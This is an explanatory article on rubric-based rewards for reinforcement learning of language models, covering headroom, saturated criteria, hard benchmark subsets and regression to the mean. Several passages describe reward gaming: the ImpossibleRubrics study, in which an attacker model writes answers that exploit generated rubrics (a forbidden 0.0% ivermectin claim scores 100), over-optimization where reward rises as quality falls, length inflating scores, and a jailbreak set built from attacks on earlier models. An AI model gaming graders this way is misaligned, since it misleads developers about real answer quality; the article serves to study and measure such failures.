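# Restoring headroom in expert rubrics: harder prompts and revised criteria

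## What headroom in a rubric is and how it is lost

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward is easy to compute when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. No such program exists for medical advice or an explanation of a financial risk. For tasks like these, developers can use per-item rubrics, which are lists of criteria that someone, ideally an expert in the subject, has written to grade answers to one particular prompt. Each criterion is a single checkable statement, such as "recommends urgent imaging", with a weight for its importance.

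A second language model, the grader, reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The training method comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who combined the marks like this:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is therefore the weighted share of the criteria met. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. One of their medical prompts concerns the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric puts weight 5 on using the right formula, 5 on recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and only 2 on interpreting one of the laboratory values. Some rubrics also give negative weights to errors. For these rubrics, Rezaei, Vacareanu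 and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, divide by the positive weights alone, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and makes none of the listed errors still scores 1.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on 1-to-10 ratings that a grader gave without a rubric. The best variant gave the grader the whole rubric and took one overall rating. The weighted sum, which is the formula above, scored somewhat lower. Language models wrote most of the rubrics, working from reference answers. In a direct comparison, human-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8% and machine-written ones to 35.9%. Machine-written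 rubrics made without a reference answer led to 32.0%. Rezaei and colleagues used human-written rubrics, which averaged 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert problems in the sciences and mathematics.

All of this work trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes several answers to the same prompt. These answers form a rollout group. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage:

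advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. An older method, PPO, trains a separate model to predict the reward, and that model is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO avoids the separate model by using the group's average, but this means that only comparisons within the group count. An answer with a reward of 0.9 has no effect if every other answer also got 0.9, while an answer with a reward of 0.3 is strongly reinforced if the others got 0.1.

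### Headroom and discrimination

Headroom is the gap between the average score of current answers and the maximum the rubric allows. If eight answers average 0.9 out of 1, the headroom is 0.1. A criterion or a whole rubric discriminates if it gives different scores to different answers in the group. A rubric with no headroom cannot discriminate, because every answer has the maximum score. But a rubric with headroom can also fail to discriminate, if every answer gets the same score below the maximum.

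If an expert adds a demanding criterion and all eight answers miss it, the average reward falls and headroom opens, but the policy learns nothing from the addition. *RuACT* (2026), a study of criteria that have no effect on training, explains why. A criterion with the same verdict on every answer adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group mean removes that amount. The criterion's weight still enlarges the denominator of the reward formula, but this shrinks the differences between rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same whatever the weight. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), who measure headroom as one minus the group mean, found that replacing criteria reopened headroom slightly more often (80.0% of replacements) than it restored differences between rewards (78.2%).

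### A worked example

In an example prompt, a patient describes a sudden, severe headache. The rubric checks whether the answer recommends urgent imaging (weight 5), warns the patient not to drive (weight 3) and explains the advice in plain language (weight 2). All eight answers in the group meet the first two criteria, but only four use plain language. Those four receive a reward of 10/10, or 1.0, and the other four receive 8/10, or 0.8. Every reward is 0.1 from the mean of 0.9, so the standard deviation is 0.1 and the advantages are +1 and −1.

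The expert thought plain language the least important of the three criteria, but it now determines the whole update, and its low weight does not make the update smaller. If four answers had failed to recommend imaging instead, the rewards would have been 1.0 and 0.5, the standard deviation 0.25, and the advantages again +1 and −1. A lapse of style and a possibly fatal omission therefore produce updates of the same size. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mismatch to the points on a criterion, which reflect how much it should count and don't measure how strongly it separates the current answers.

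The table shows several other cases for the same prompt. In the last two, the expert has added a fourth criterion, with weight 10, that no answer meets.

| Verdicts on the eight answers | Rewards | Headroom | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four miss plain language | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.10 | +1 and −1 |
| Four miss urgent imaging | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.25 | +1 and −1 |
| One misses plain language | seven at 1.0, one at 0.8 | 0.025 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
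| All meet everything | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four miss plain language, all miss the new criterion | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.55 | +1 and −1 |
| All miss only the new criterion | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The fifth row has more than five times the headroom of the first but exactly the same training signal. In the bottom row, half the available score is unearned, yet the group contributes nothing to training.

The updates in the top two rows are the same size because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division gives extra weight to questions on which rewards barely vary because the questions are too easy or too hard. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) expresses the effect as the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the share of answers that pass.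 This derivative is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 when half the answers pass and about 4.6 when 95% do. Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. In the headache example, the advantages would then be ±0.1 for plain language and ±0.25 for imaging, so the expert's weights would affect the updates again, but the zeros in the table would not change.

Suppose instead that all eight answers are equally plain and the grader is erratic on this criterion, passing four and failing four. The rewards are still 1.0 and 0.8 and the advantages +1 and −1, so the training algorithm cannot distinguish this case from one where the answers really differ in plainness. It pushes the policy toward whatever the four passing answers happened to share. The third row is worse if the one failure is a grading mistake, because a good answer is then pushed down harder than any other answer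 in the table. The same errors would do much less harm in a group where the imaging criterion still split the answers. A random 0.2 cannot reverse a real gap of 0.5, so every answer that recommends imaging would still outscore every answer that does not. Grading noise that was tolerable early in training can therefore dominate later, even if the grader has not changed.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) derives this by treating each reward as true quality plus noise. The variance of the rewards is roughly the variance of quality plus the variance of the noise, and GRPO rescales this total to one for every prompt. As differences in quality shrink, noise makes up more of the update, while the update's size stays the same. On general chat prompts, removing this rescaling raised the trained model's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 48.74%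 to 52.57%, and its score on a set of creative-writing prompts from 61.1 to 68.1. The rewards in that experiment came from a trained reward model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to rubrics. The rescaling made little difference in mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards, as one would expect if noise is the cause. *RAGEN-2* (2026) analyzes the statistics of the update itself and reaches a matching result. Under GRPO's scaling, and with other factors equal, halving the variance of a prompt's rewards doubles the minimum noise in the update that the prompt contributes.

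### Saturated criteria, saturated items, saturated datasets

A criterion is saturated when every answer in the group fully meets it. In the headache example, imaging and driving are saturated and plain language is not. *RuACT* measured how common this is while a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on the medical prompts of Gunjal and colleagues. Of 122,768 observations of a criterion in a rollout group, 35.69% were saturated and another 25.19% were what the study calls unreachable, meaning that no answer met the criterion. So about three criteria in five had no effect on the update, and 75.06% of the groups contained both kinds. The share with no effect hardly changed between the checkpoints the study shows, which suggests that, at least in this experiment, criteria failed to separate answers throughout training and not only as the policy approached full marks.

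Unreachable and saturated criteria fail for different reasons. *RuACT* took 100 cases in which the untrained model's answers had all missed a criterion and stated that criterion in the prompt. The share of answers meeting it rose from 1.13% to 91.25%, so the model could usually do what the expert wanted but almost never did so unprompted. Sampling more answers helped little, since even 64 attempts produced a success for only 21% of the criteria. The problem with saturated criteria was the measurement. A separate grader, scoring the same answers on a finer scale, found differences in quality on 71% of saturated criteria, against 29% of unreachable ones. Those finer scores also came from a language model and were not confirmed by an expert, but they suggest that answers with full marks often differ in quality.

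An item, meaning a prompt together with its rubric, is saturated when all its criteria are. Every answer in the group then gets the same reward, and the prompt drops out of the update. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, counted such groups in a setting where the model in training also writes the rubrics. Of 32,653 groups, 24.5% had no spread in reward. Every answer scored 0.8 or higher in 95.5% of these tied groups, and 0.2 or lower in only 2.2%. The share of tied groups did not grow over the run, but the average standard deviation within groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.064, which by the argument above makes noise matter more. A tie can also occur because the policy wrote eight nearly identical answers, which no criterion could separate. Chen and colleagues therefore check how much the answers vary in wording and meaning before they attribute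 a tie to the rubric.

A dataset is saturated when most of its items are. Checking for this requires the scores within each group of answers to the same prompt, because an average over the dataset can hide it. An average of 0.9 could mean that every item has a little headroom, or that nine items in ten already get full marks and the policy fails the tenth completely. A dataset that averages 0.6 can still give GRPO no training signal. This happens when each rubric contains only criteria that all answers meet and criteria that none meet, so all answers to a prompt get the same score.

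### How improvement uses up a rubric

Yazdani and colleagues use a model from educational testing that shows how a criterion stops distinguishing between answers. Each criterion has a difficulty, which is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it, and a steepness, which is how sharply that chance rises with quality. (They call the steepness "discrimination". It depends only on the criterion, whereas discrimination within a rollout group also depends on how good the current answers are.) For a criterion of steepness 1 and eight answers of equal quality, the chance that all eight meet the criterion is about 0.4% when their quality matches the difficulty, 25% when it is one unit higher, and 83% when it is two units higher. At steepness 2, the chance reaches 83% at one unit above the difficulty. The steepest criteria, which are the most useful before they saturate, therefore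 saturate soonest once the policy's answers exceed their difficulty.

Answers that get full credit on a rubric can still have room to improve. Rezaei and colleagues describe a chemistry prompt on testing for carbon dioxide, with a criterion that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. Two answers mention it and get full credit, although one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility and the other usefully notes that the reaction is specific to the gas. Continued training on such a rubric can also make the model worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that policies trained on rubric rewards first improved and then declined on tasks unlike their training data. This is over-optimization, in which, past some point in training, reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

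Shifting weight toward the criteria that still split the group takes little effort, and in *RuACT*'s tests it raised the average benchmark score slightly, from 56.52% to 57.28%. But it only redistributes the discrimination that is left. To create more, developers can change the prompts, either by keeping only the items on which current models score badly or by asking experts for new ones that a model fails. Or they can keep the prompts and add, replace, reword or reweight criteria after looking at what models now write. Either way, they should aim for criteria that some answers meet and others miss. Low scores don't reliably indicate such criteria, as the bottom row of the table shows.

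Headroom gained from harder prompts or revised criteria may not be real. A factually wrong criterion will fail every good answer, which looks the same as difficulty. An ambiguous criterion may split the group of answers at random, and so appear to restore both headroom and discrimination. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) guard against this in mathematics by keeping a criterion only if its verdicts vary across the sampled answers and correlate with reaching the correct result. Open-ended tasks have no correct result to correlate with, so they need a different check.

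A second doubt is that prompts a model fails on are not typical of what users want, and training on them may skew the policy toward rare cases or toward the particular weaknesses of the model used to select them. Restoring headroom also takes effort. An expert rubric of eighteen criteria takes a specialist's time to write and more time to revise, the grader must judge every new criterion on every answer, and a policy that keeps improving will eventually saturate the replacements too.

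## Hard subsets: keeping the items on which current models score lowest

A developer who already has a dataset of prompts and rubrics can restore headroom without writing anything new, by keeping only the items on which models still score badly. These items are the hard subset. To make one, the developer:

1. chooses a selection panel, the group of models whose scores will decide what counts as hard;
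2. has every model in the panel answer every prompt, and has the grader score each answer against that prompt's rubric;
3. averages the panel's scores on each item;
4. ranks the items by this average and keeps either a fixed share from the bottom, such as the lowest half, or everything under a threshold, such as 0.45.

A fixed share settles how many items remain but not how hard they are, because the lowest half of an easy dataset is still fairly easy. A threshold settles the difficulty, but may leave very few items once models improve. In this invented example, three models have answered four prompts:

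| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

Both rules keep items 3 and 4. The panel's average falls from 0.525 on four items to 0.40 on two, so headroom rises from 0.475 to 0.60, although the answers and criteria are unchanged. Model C's score falls from 0.475 to 0.25, while Model A's stays at 0.55 because the selection dropped item 2, Model A's weakest item, on which the other two models did well.

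In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) applied the fixed-share rule to 600 finance tasks and 500 legal tasks written by 182 professionals. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, with weights from −10 to 10. They ran 20 chat models on every task three times, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the grader, and kept the 300 finance tasks and 250 legal tasks with the lowest average scores across the models. The best score fell from 0.51 on the full finance set to 0.39 on the hard half, and from 0.50 to 0.37 in law. The team also gave some of the stronger models web search and a code interpreter, but no score on the hard halves rose above 0.40.

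Halving the dataset thus gave the best model 0.12 or 0.13 of extra headroom. The gain is modest because the other half was also far from saturated. If one model got both top finance scores, it averaged about 0.63 on the easier 300 tasks, leaving more than a third of the credit there unearned. A hard subset only concentrates the headroom that a dataset already has. Here it keeps about 62% of the credit that the best model had not earned and discards the other 38%, along with 300 tasks that experts took time to write.

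An answer can also score low under these rubrics because it misses positive criteria, or because it meets them but loses the points through errors that carry negative weights. An item's average score doesn't distinguish between the two, so a developer who wants to know what a hard subset tests has to look at the criteria one by one.

### How long the headroom lasted on HealthBench Hard

The best-known hard subset contains 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, the medical benchmark on which Gunjal and colleagues tested their models. OpenAI released both the benchmark and the subset in May 2025. In a chart from OpenAI, its o3 model, the best at the time, scores 59.8% on the full benchmark and 31.6% on the hard subset, while the older GPT-4o scores 32.0% and 0.0%. GPT-4o's average on the hard subset may have been negative, since the scoring rule that Akyürek and colleagues adopted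 from HealthBench sets negative averages to zero.

Scores drop further when a subset keeps a fifth of the items (28 points for o3) than when it keeps half (12 or 13 points for the top model on PRBench). The smaller subset also discards more items, and the 4,000 left out held roughly two thirds of all the credit o3 had failed to earn, even though o3 averaged about 67% on them.

Models used up about a fifth of the new headroom within three months. In August 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported 46.2% on Hard for the version that reasons before it answers, and 40.3% for a smaller version. Progress on the subset then almost stopped, as the 2026 cards show. The table's figures for GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected on September 22.

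| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Mean answer length (characters) | Hard, length-adjusted | HealthBench Professional, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.6 | 2,880 | 34.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.4 | 4,049 | 25.4 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.9 | 2,585 | 34.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.3 | 2,161 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.8 | 2,289 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 1,751 | 33.1 | 60.5 |
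| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2 | 1,697 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's positive criteria. On Hard, it subtracts 3.92 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.1, whose answers run to about 4,000 characters, loses about 16 points. The rate is lower on the full benchmark (2.99 points) and on HealthBench Professional, a newer test built around clinicians' use (1.47). If these rates reflect how much length raises scores on each test, length helps most on the hard subset, and models could close part of the gap there by writing more.

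Sixteen months after the release, OpenAI's strongest model still had more than 60 points of headroom. But from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the adjusted score on Hard rose by only 1.9 points, while the score on HealthBench Professional rose by 18.5. Both cards describe HealthBench as "approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models" and recommend the Professional version because gains on it predicted gains on other held-out tests much better. HealthBench Hard therefore seems to have plenty of headroom but little ability left to distinguish between models, at least the newest ones. Some of the missing points were probably lost on faulty criteria that a good answer should not meet. Some may reflect a choice by OpenAI to make its models terser, which the length adjustment corrects for only roughly.

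Scores from different cards are also hard to compare. GPT-5 scored 46.2% in its own card and 41.6% in the card of July 2026, before any adjustment for length. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from recent snapshots of older models and may differ from the published ones. The 4.6-point difference, on the same prompts, is larger than the whole length-adjusted gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so only scores measured the same way can show whether headroom is shrinking.

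Other hard sets have lost more of their headroom. After an earlier set became saturated, OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around conversations that its models were handling badly. These benchmarks test whether answers comply with OpenAI's safety policies. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.93 or higher in seven of the eight categories. It may be easier to train a model to comply with policies, graded pass or fail, than to include the many things a physician wants to see in an answer.

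### Hard for which models?

Which prompts count as hard depends on the models used to test them. In PRBench, strong models' scores differed widely on the same criteria. On legal criteria about international tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. On a similar group of finance criteria, the leading model scored 0.76 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34. A panel of Grok models would have put many tax questions in the hard half that a panel of GPT models would have left out. Akyürek and colleagues limited this problem by averaging over 20 models from several developers.

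A panel of models from one developer also makes later models look better than they are. The effect is easiest to see when someone has deliberately selected for failure. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful help, from attacks that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse less often on this set than Astra does, which OpenAI says in its card is expected because of how the prompts were produced. Astra also had new training against such attacks, and this kind of test can't show how much of its lead comes from that training and how much from not having been the target. To measure the two separately, half of the prompts would have to come from attacks on Astra itself.

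Smaller models can also make progress on a subset that is hard for leading models. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) used rubric rewards to train a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, and reports a HealthBench Hard score comparable to that of Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model about eight times as large. The *RuACT* experiment with stated criteria suggests that many items may be hard only because models leave out what the expert wanted unless told to include it.

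### Regression to the mean

An item's score is partly luck. A model that usually earns 0.6 on a prompt may earn 0.4 on one attempt because it happened to leave out a caveat or the grader misread a sentence. Ranking items by score moves the unlucky ones toward the bottom, so a hard subset includes some items that are not especially hard. If the same models answer again, the bad luck does not repeat and the scores on these items rise, an effect called regression to the mean. It matters for any benchmark that reports the same scores it used to select its hard items. PRBench does this, because its selection panel consists of the 20 models in its results.

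A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose that the true level of an item, averaged over models, varies between items with standard deviation τ, and that a single answer's score varies around its true level with standard deviation σ. Averaging n independent answers shrinks the variance due to chance to σ²/n. When a developer keeps the lowest items, the share of their shortfall that is only luck is

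share due to luck = (σ²/n) / (τ² + σ²/n)

For a bell-shaped distribution, the mean of the lowest half is about 0.80 standard deviations below the overall mean. The table uses 0.15 for both τ and σ. These values are guesses, chosen to give a drop of about 0.12 for a panel of 20, which is close to what PRBench found.

| Selection panel | Drop from full set to hard half | Share due to luck | Drop that disappears on a second attempt |
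|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model, one answer per item | 0.169 | 50% | 0.085 |
| 3 models, one answer each | 0.138 | 25% | 0.035 |
| 20 models, one answer each | 0.123 | 5% | 0.006 |
| 20 models, three answers each | 0.121 | 2% | 0.002 |

With 20 models, regression to the mean should account for less than one of the 12 points. Even if the chance variation were twice as large, at 0.30, regression would account for only about two points with one answer per model. So the PRBench subsets are nearly as hard as they look for the models in the panel. With a single model, half of the apparent new headroom would disappear when the model answered again.

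Averaging removes only errors that are independent from answer to answer. A wrong criterion lowers all 20 scores on every attempt, so its item stays in the hard subset however many models the developer adds. A weakness specific to one model persists when that model answers again, but a model from outside the panel doesn't share it, so the subset will be slightly easier for it.

The HealthBench chart allows a rough check on this last effect because it includes two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that OpenAI released in August 2025, after the benchmark. On Hard, gpt-oss-120b drops 27.6 points, from 57.6 to 30.0, while o3, which starts from about the same score, drops 28.2. The smaller gpt-oss-20b drops 31.7 points, compared with 33.9 for o1, which also starts from a similar score. If the panel consisted of the models that OpenAI tested at launch, the newer model dropped slightly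 less in both pairs, as regression to the mean would predict. But the differences are small, and all four models have the same developer and may share many weaknesses.

### What a small panel does to a ranking

Selecting hard items with a panel of three models and one attempt each can reorder a ranking. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report results on an unselected set of tasks and on a set they call selection-amplified. Their benchmark tests rubrics that language models write. Each task supplies a small packet of documents and requires a conclusion that the documents don't support, such as a definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents Covid-19. A generator model writes a rubric for the task, then an attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. The rubric counts as exploited if this answer scores at least as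 high as an honest reference answer while making claims ruled out by the task's certificate, a list of permitted and forbidden claims.

In the ivermectin case, one generated rubric gave full credit for stating a probability of 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. The attacker's answer stated 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents allow no estimate, scored 36.

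Qin and colleagues ran eleven generators on 150 tasks, the Full-150 set. For the Hard-45 set they kept tasks on which at least two of three reference generators had been exploited. The reference generators appear to be Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Higher rates are worse:

| Generator | In the selection panel? | Exploited, Full-150 | Exploited, Hard-45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | yes | 18% | 98% |
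| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 18% | 96% |
| Opus 4.8 | yes | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no | 26% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | no | 17% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5 | no | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 15% | 67% |
| Opus 5 | no | 8% | 36% |

GPT-5.4-mini scores lowest of the generators on Full-150, yet it beats Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on Hard-45. DeepSeek's model beats those two by one point on Full-150 and by at least 27 points on Hard-45. The obvious explanation is that the selection of the 45 tasks took into account failures by Haiku and Sonnet but not failures by the other models. The comparison is imperfect because only 26 of the 45 hard tasks come from Full-150, and the rest were added to the benchmark later.

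To find out how much was luck, Qin and colleagues had the three Claude models write new rubrics for the hard tasks, six per task for Opus 4.8 and three per task for each of the others. The exploitation rate fell by 7.7 points to 63.3% for Opus, by 14.5 points to 81.5% for Sonnet and by 15.8 points to 82.2% for Haiku. On 27 of the 45 tasks, some of the Opus rubrics were exploited and others were not, so a single rubric is weak evidence of whether such a task is hard for Opus. The team also had GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not used to select the tasks, write two more rubrics for each of 20 tasks. Its rate did not fall in the same way, and the attacker succeeded on 7, 7 and 6 of the 20 tasks across the three sets of rubrics.

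Regression to the mean would produce this contrast, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Qin and colleagues point out that almost any change in a rate of 96% or 98% would be a fall, whatever the cause, and 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small fall for Sol. Even taken at face value, the falls account for only about a sixth of the rise from Full-150 to Hard-45 for the three Claude models, so most of the difficulty remains on a second attempt.

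Much of the difficulty also carries over to newer models. Opus 5 was exploited on 12 of the 150 tasks, all of them among the 26 identified as hard from older models' results. The hard set's scores are misleading mainly about the differences between models. With each type of task weighted equally, Haiku's rate on Full-150 is about 5 points above Opus 4.8's. On the hard set, the gap is around 20 points even after the new draws. Some of the widening comes from a change in the mix of tasks, since conflicts between sources make up a sixth of Full-150 and almost half of Hard-45.

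Results depend on the checker, the model that decides whether an attack violates the certificate, as well as on the panel. Qin and colleagues changed only the checker and kept the same 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, the same attacks on them and the same judge's scores. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as checker, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who reports the headroom of a hard subset should therefore name the grader along with the panel. Reporting results on the full set beside those on the hard one, as both *PRBench* and *ImpossibleRubrics* do, takes little extra work and lets readers see how much of the difficulty came from selection.

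### Low scores and useful training signal

For testing, an item that every current model fails can be valuable, because it will register the first model that passes. For training with GRPO it is worthless until the policy sometimes passes. If each of G answers meets a criterion with probability p, independently of the others, all of them meet it with probability p^G and all miss it with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group disagrees, and so that the criterion can affect the update, is

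chance of disagreement = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that one answer meets the criterion | Disagreement among 8 answers | Disagreement among 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.80 or 0.20 | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 8% | 47% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a criterion that the policy meets once in a hundred attempts splits a group of eight as rarely as one that it misses once in a hundred. Keeping the lowest-scoring items therefore risks replacing items that all answers pass with items that none pass. A larger group helps, but a group of 64 requires eight times as much generation and grading as a group of eight. Most of the unreachable criteria in *RuACT* stayed unmet even with 64 answers, so their p must have been well below 0.01.

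The symmetry between low and high pass rates holds at any single point in training, but not over time. As the policy improves, a criterion's pass rate rises from 0.05 toward 0.5, where nearly every group contains both passes and failures, and only later toward 1. A criterion that starts at 0.95 can only rise toward 1, where the signal disappears. Hard items therefore supply signal for longer, provided the policy can begin to learn them.

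Partial credit makes it more likely that learning can start. A mathematics problem with a single right answer is graded on one criterion, whereas finance tasks in PRBench have a median of 16, any of which may split the group. If all 16 were independent and had a p of only 0.05, at least one would split a group of eight in 99.9% of cases. With a p of 0.01, at least one would do so in 72% of cases, compared with 8% for a single criterion. These are upper estimates, because real criteria aren't independent and an answer that misses one point often misses related ones. The one criterion that splits the group may also be minor, like plain language in the headache example. Still, a rubric item with a score of 0.2 usually provides more training signal than a mathematics problem that the policy never solves.

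A rubric gives more partial credit when the expert divides it into finer criteria. One PRBench task asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. To earn the 10 points for one criterion, an answer must name all four steps to take after an early warning, from timing payments to selling assets. If an answer names each step independently with a probability of one half, it names all four with a probability of about 0.06. In a group of eight such answers, there is then only a 40% chance that some meet the criterion and others fail it. With a separate criterion for each step, that chance would be 99% for each criterion. Under the benchmark's guidelines, each criterion should check exactly one thing, but the published sample includes this one, perhaps because the expert thought that taking only three of the steps would leave the bank exposed. If so,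 the bundled criterion is a better test of the answer, but a worse training signal because it distinguishes between answers less often.

### Filtering training prompts by pass rate

The most direct experiment on hard subsets in training comes from mathematics and logic puzzles, where a program checks the answer. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which tenth of a dataset a developer should train on if the budget covers only a tenth. On GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, they estimated the model's pass rate on each problem by sampling five answers before training. They then used GRPO to train separate copies of the model on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth from the middle and a random tenth, with the same number of updates for each copy. The table gives the gain in test accuracy in percentage points. The figure in parentheses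 is the share of training steps in which the answers in a group received different rewards.

| Training set | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 (4%) | 8.3 (8%) | 14.9 (7%) | 36.5 (21%) |
| Middle tenth | 26.7 (25%) | 24.3 (19%) | 28.5 (23%) | 39.4 (42%) |
| Random tenth | 29.5 (19%) | 34.9 (18%) | 36.2 (22%) | 39.4 (39%) |
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 (34%) | 39.4 (30%) | 37.3 (40%) | 40.3 (55%) |

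Training on the hardest tenth of the problems always gave the best results, beating a random tenth by 1 to 5 points. The easiest tenth barely helped the three models that already solved most of those problems. Llama, which began with a much lower pass rate, learned nearly as much from the easiest tenth as from the hardest, presumably because its easiest problems were not yet saturated. Here too, a problem's difficulty depends on the model.

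Across all their runs, Pikus and colleagues found that the share of steps with differing rewards correlated with the gain in accuracy (R² of 0.66), which supports the argument from the disagreement formula. But although the middle tenth had a higher share of such steps than the random tenth for all four models, it led to a smaller gain for three of them. A wider spread of problems apparently also helps, and selecting by difficulty can remove that benefit.

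The other tests in the study are less informative. On a puzzle that requires tracking seven shuffled objects, training on the hardest tenth of the problems beat training on a random tenth by 4 to 15 points, but a tenth of that training set is only about a dozen problems. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, the Qwen3-4B model trained on hard problems solved 40.0% of 15 questions within eight attempts and the untrained model solved 33.3%, a difference of one question. On GSM8K, the study also compared training only on problems that the model had solved less than a quarter of the time with training on the whole set. Qwen3-4B reached a test accuracy of 84% with the harder problems and 77% with the whole set, but for Qwen3-8B the figures were 86% and 85%.

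Even in the hardest tenth, 45% to 70% of the steps produced no differing rewards. The hardest problems in GSM8K are also not very hard for these models. A pass rate of zero in five attempts is weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a 0.2 chance of success on each attempt will fail all five about a third of the time, and one with a 0.05 chance will do so about three quarters of the time. Regression to the mean helped here because many problems in the "hardest" group were solvable and soon began to produce differing rewards. If the models had truly been unable to solve the problems in the subset, they would have learned very little from it, and the ranking of the four training sets might have been reversed.

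DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, filters prompts during training by discarding each group in which all answers pass or all fail, then sampling more prompts until the batch is full. Unlike a subset fixed in advance, this selection adapts as the policy changes, but it uses compute to generate answers that are then discarded. Applied to rubrics, the same rule would remove few groups, because a difference on any one criterion is enough to keep a prompt, even if that criterion is minor or the difference comes only from the grader's inconsistency.

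A panel's average score is the wrong quantity for ranking items for rubric training. An item on which 20 leading models average 0.3 may give a small policy the same low score on every attempt, while on an item at 0.7 the policy may meet the criterion with the highest weight in some answers and miss it in others. A developer can check for this by sampling eight or more answers per prompt from the policy itself and recording which criteria only some of the answers meet, and how much those criteria weigh. The check needs repeating during training because, as the policy improves, some of the selected items will become too easy for it, and some that the first round rejected will no longer be too hard.

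## Asking experts to write prompts that defeat a current model

A hard subset contains only existing prompts, so a developer runs out of hard ones as models improve. In adversarial prompt collection, experts write new prompts and test them on a live model as they go, and the developer keeps the prompts that the model fails. The experts learn from the answers where the model is weak and can aim the next draft there.

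### The loop

A single prompt usually goes through these steps:

1. The expert drafts a prompt, often with a reference answer.
2. A live model answers it.
3. The expert, or a grader with a rubric, decides whether the answer fails.
4. If the model succeeds, the expert revises the prompt and tries again, or gives it up.
5. If the model fails, the expert writes the rubric.
6. A second expert checks the prompt and the rubric.

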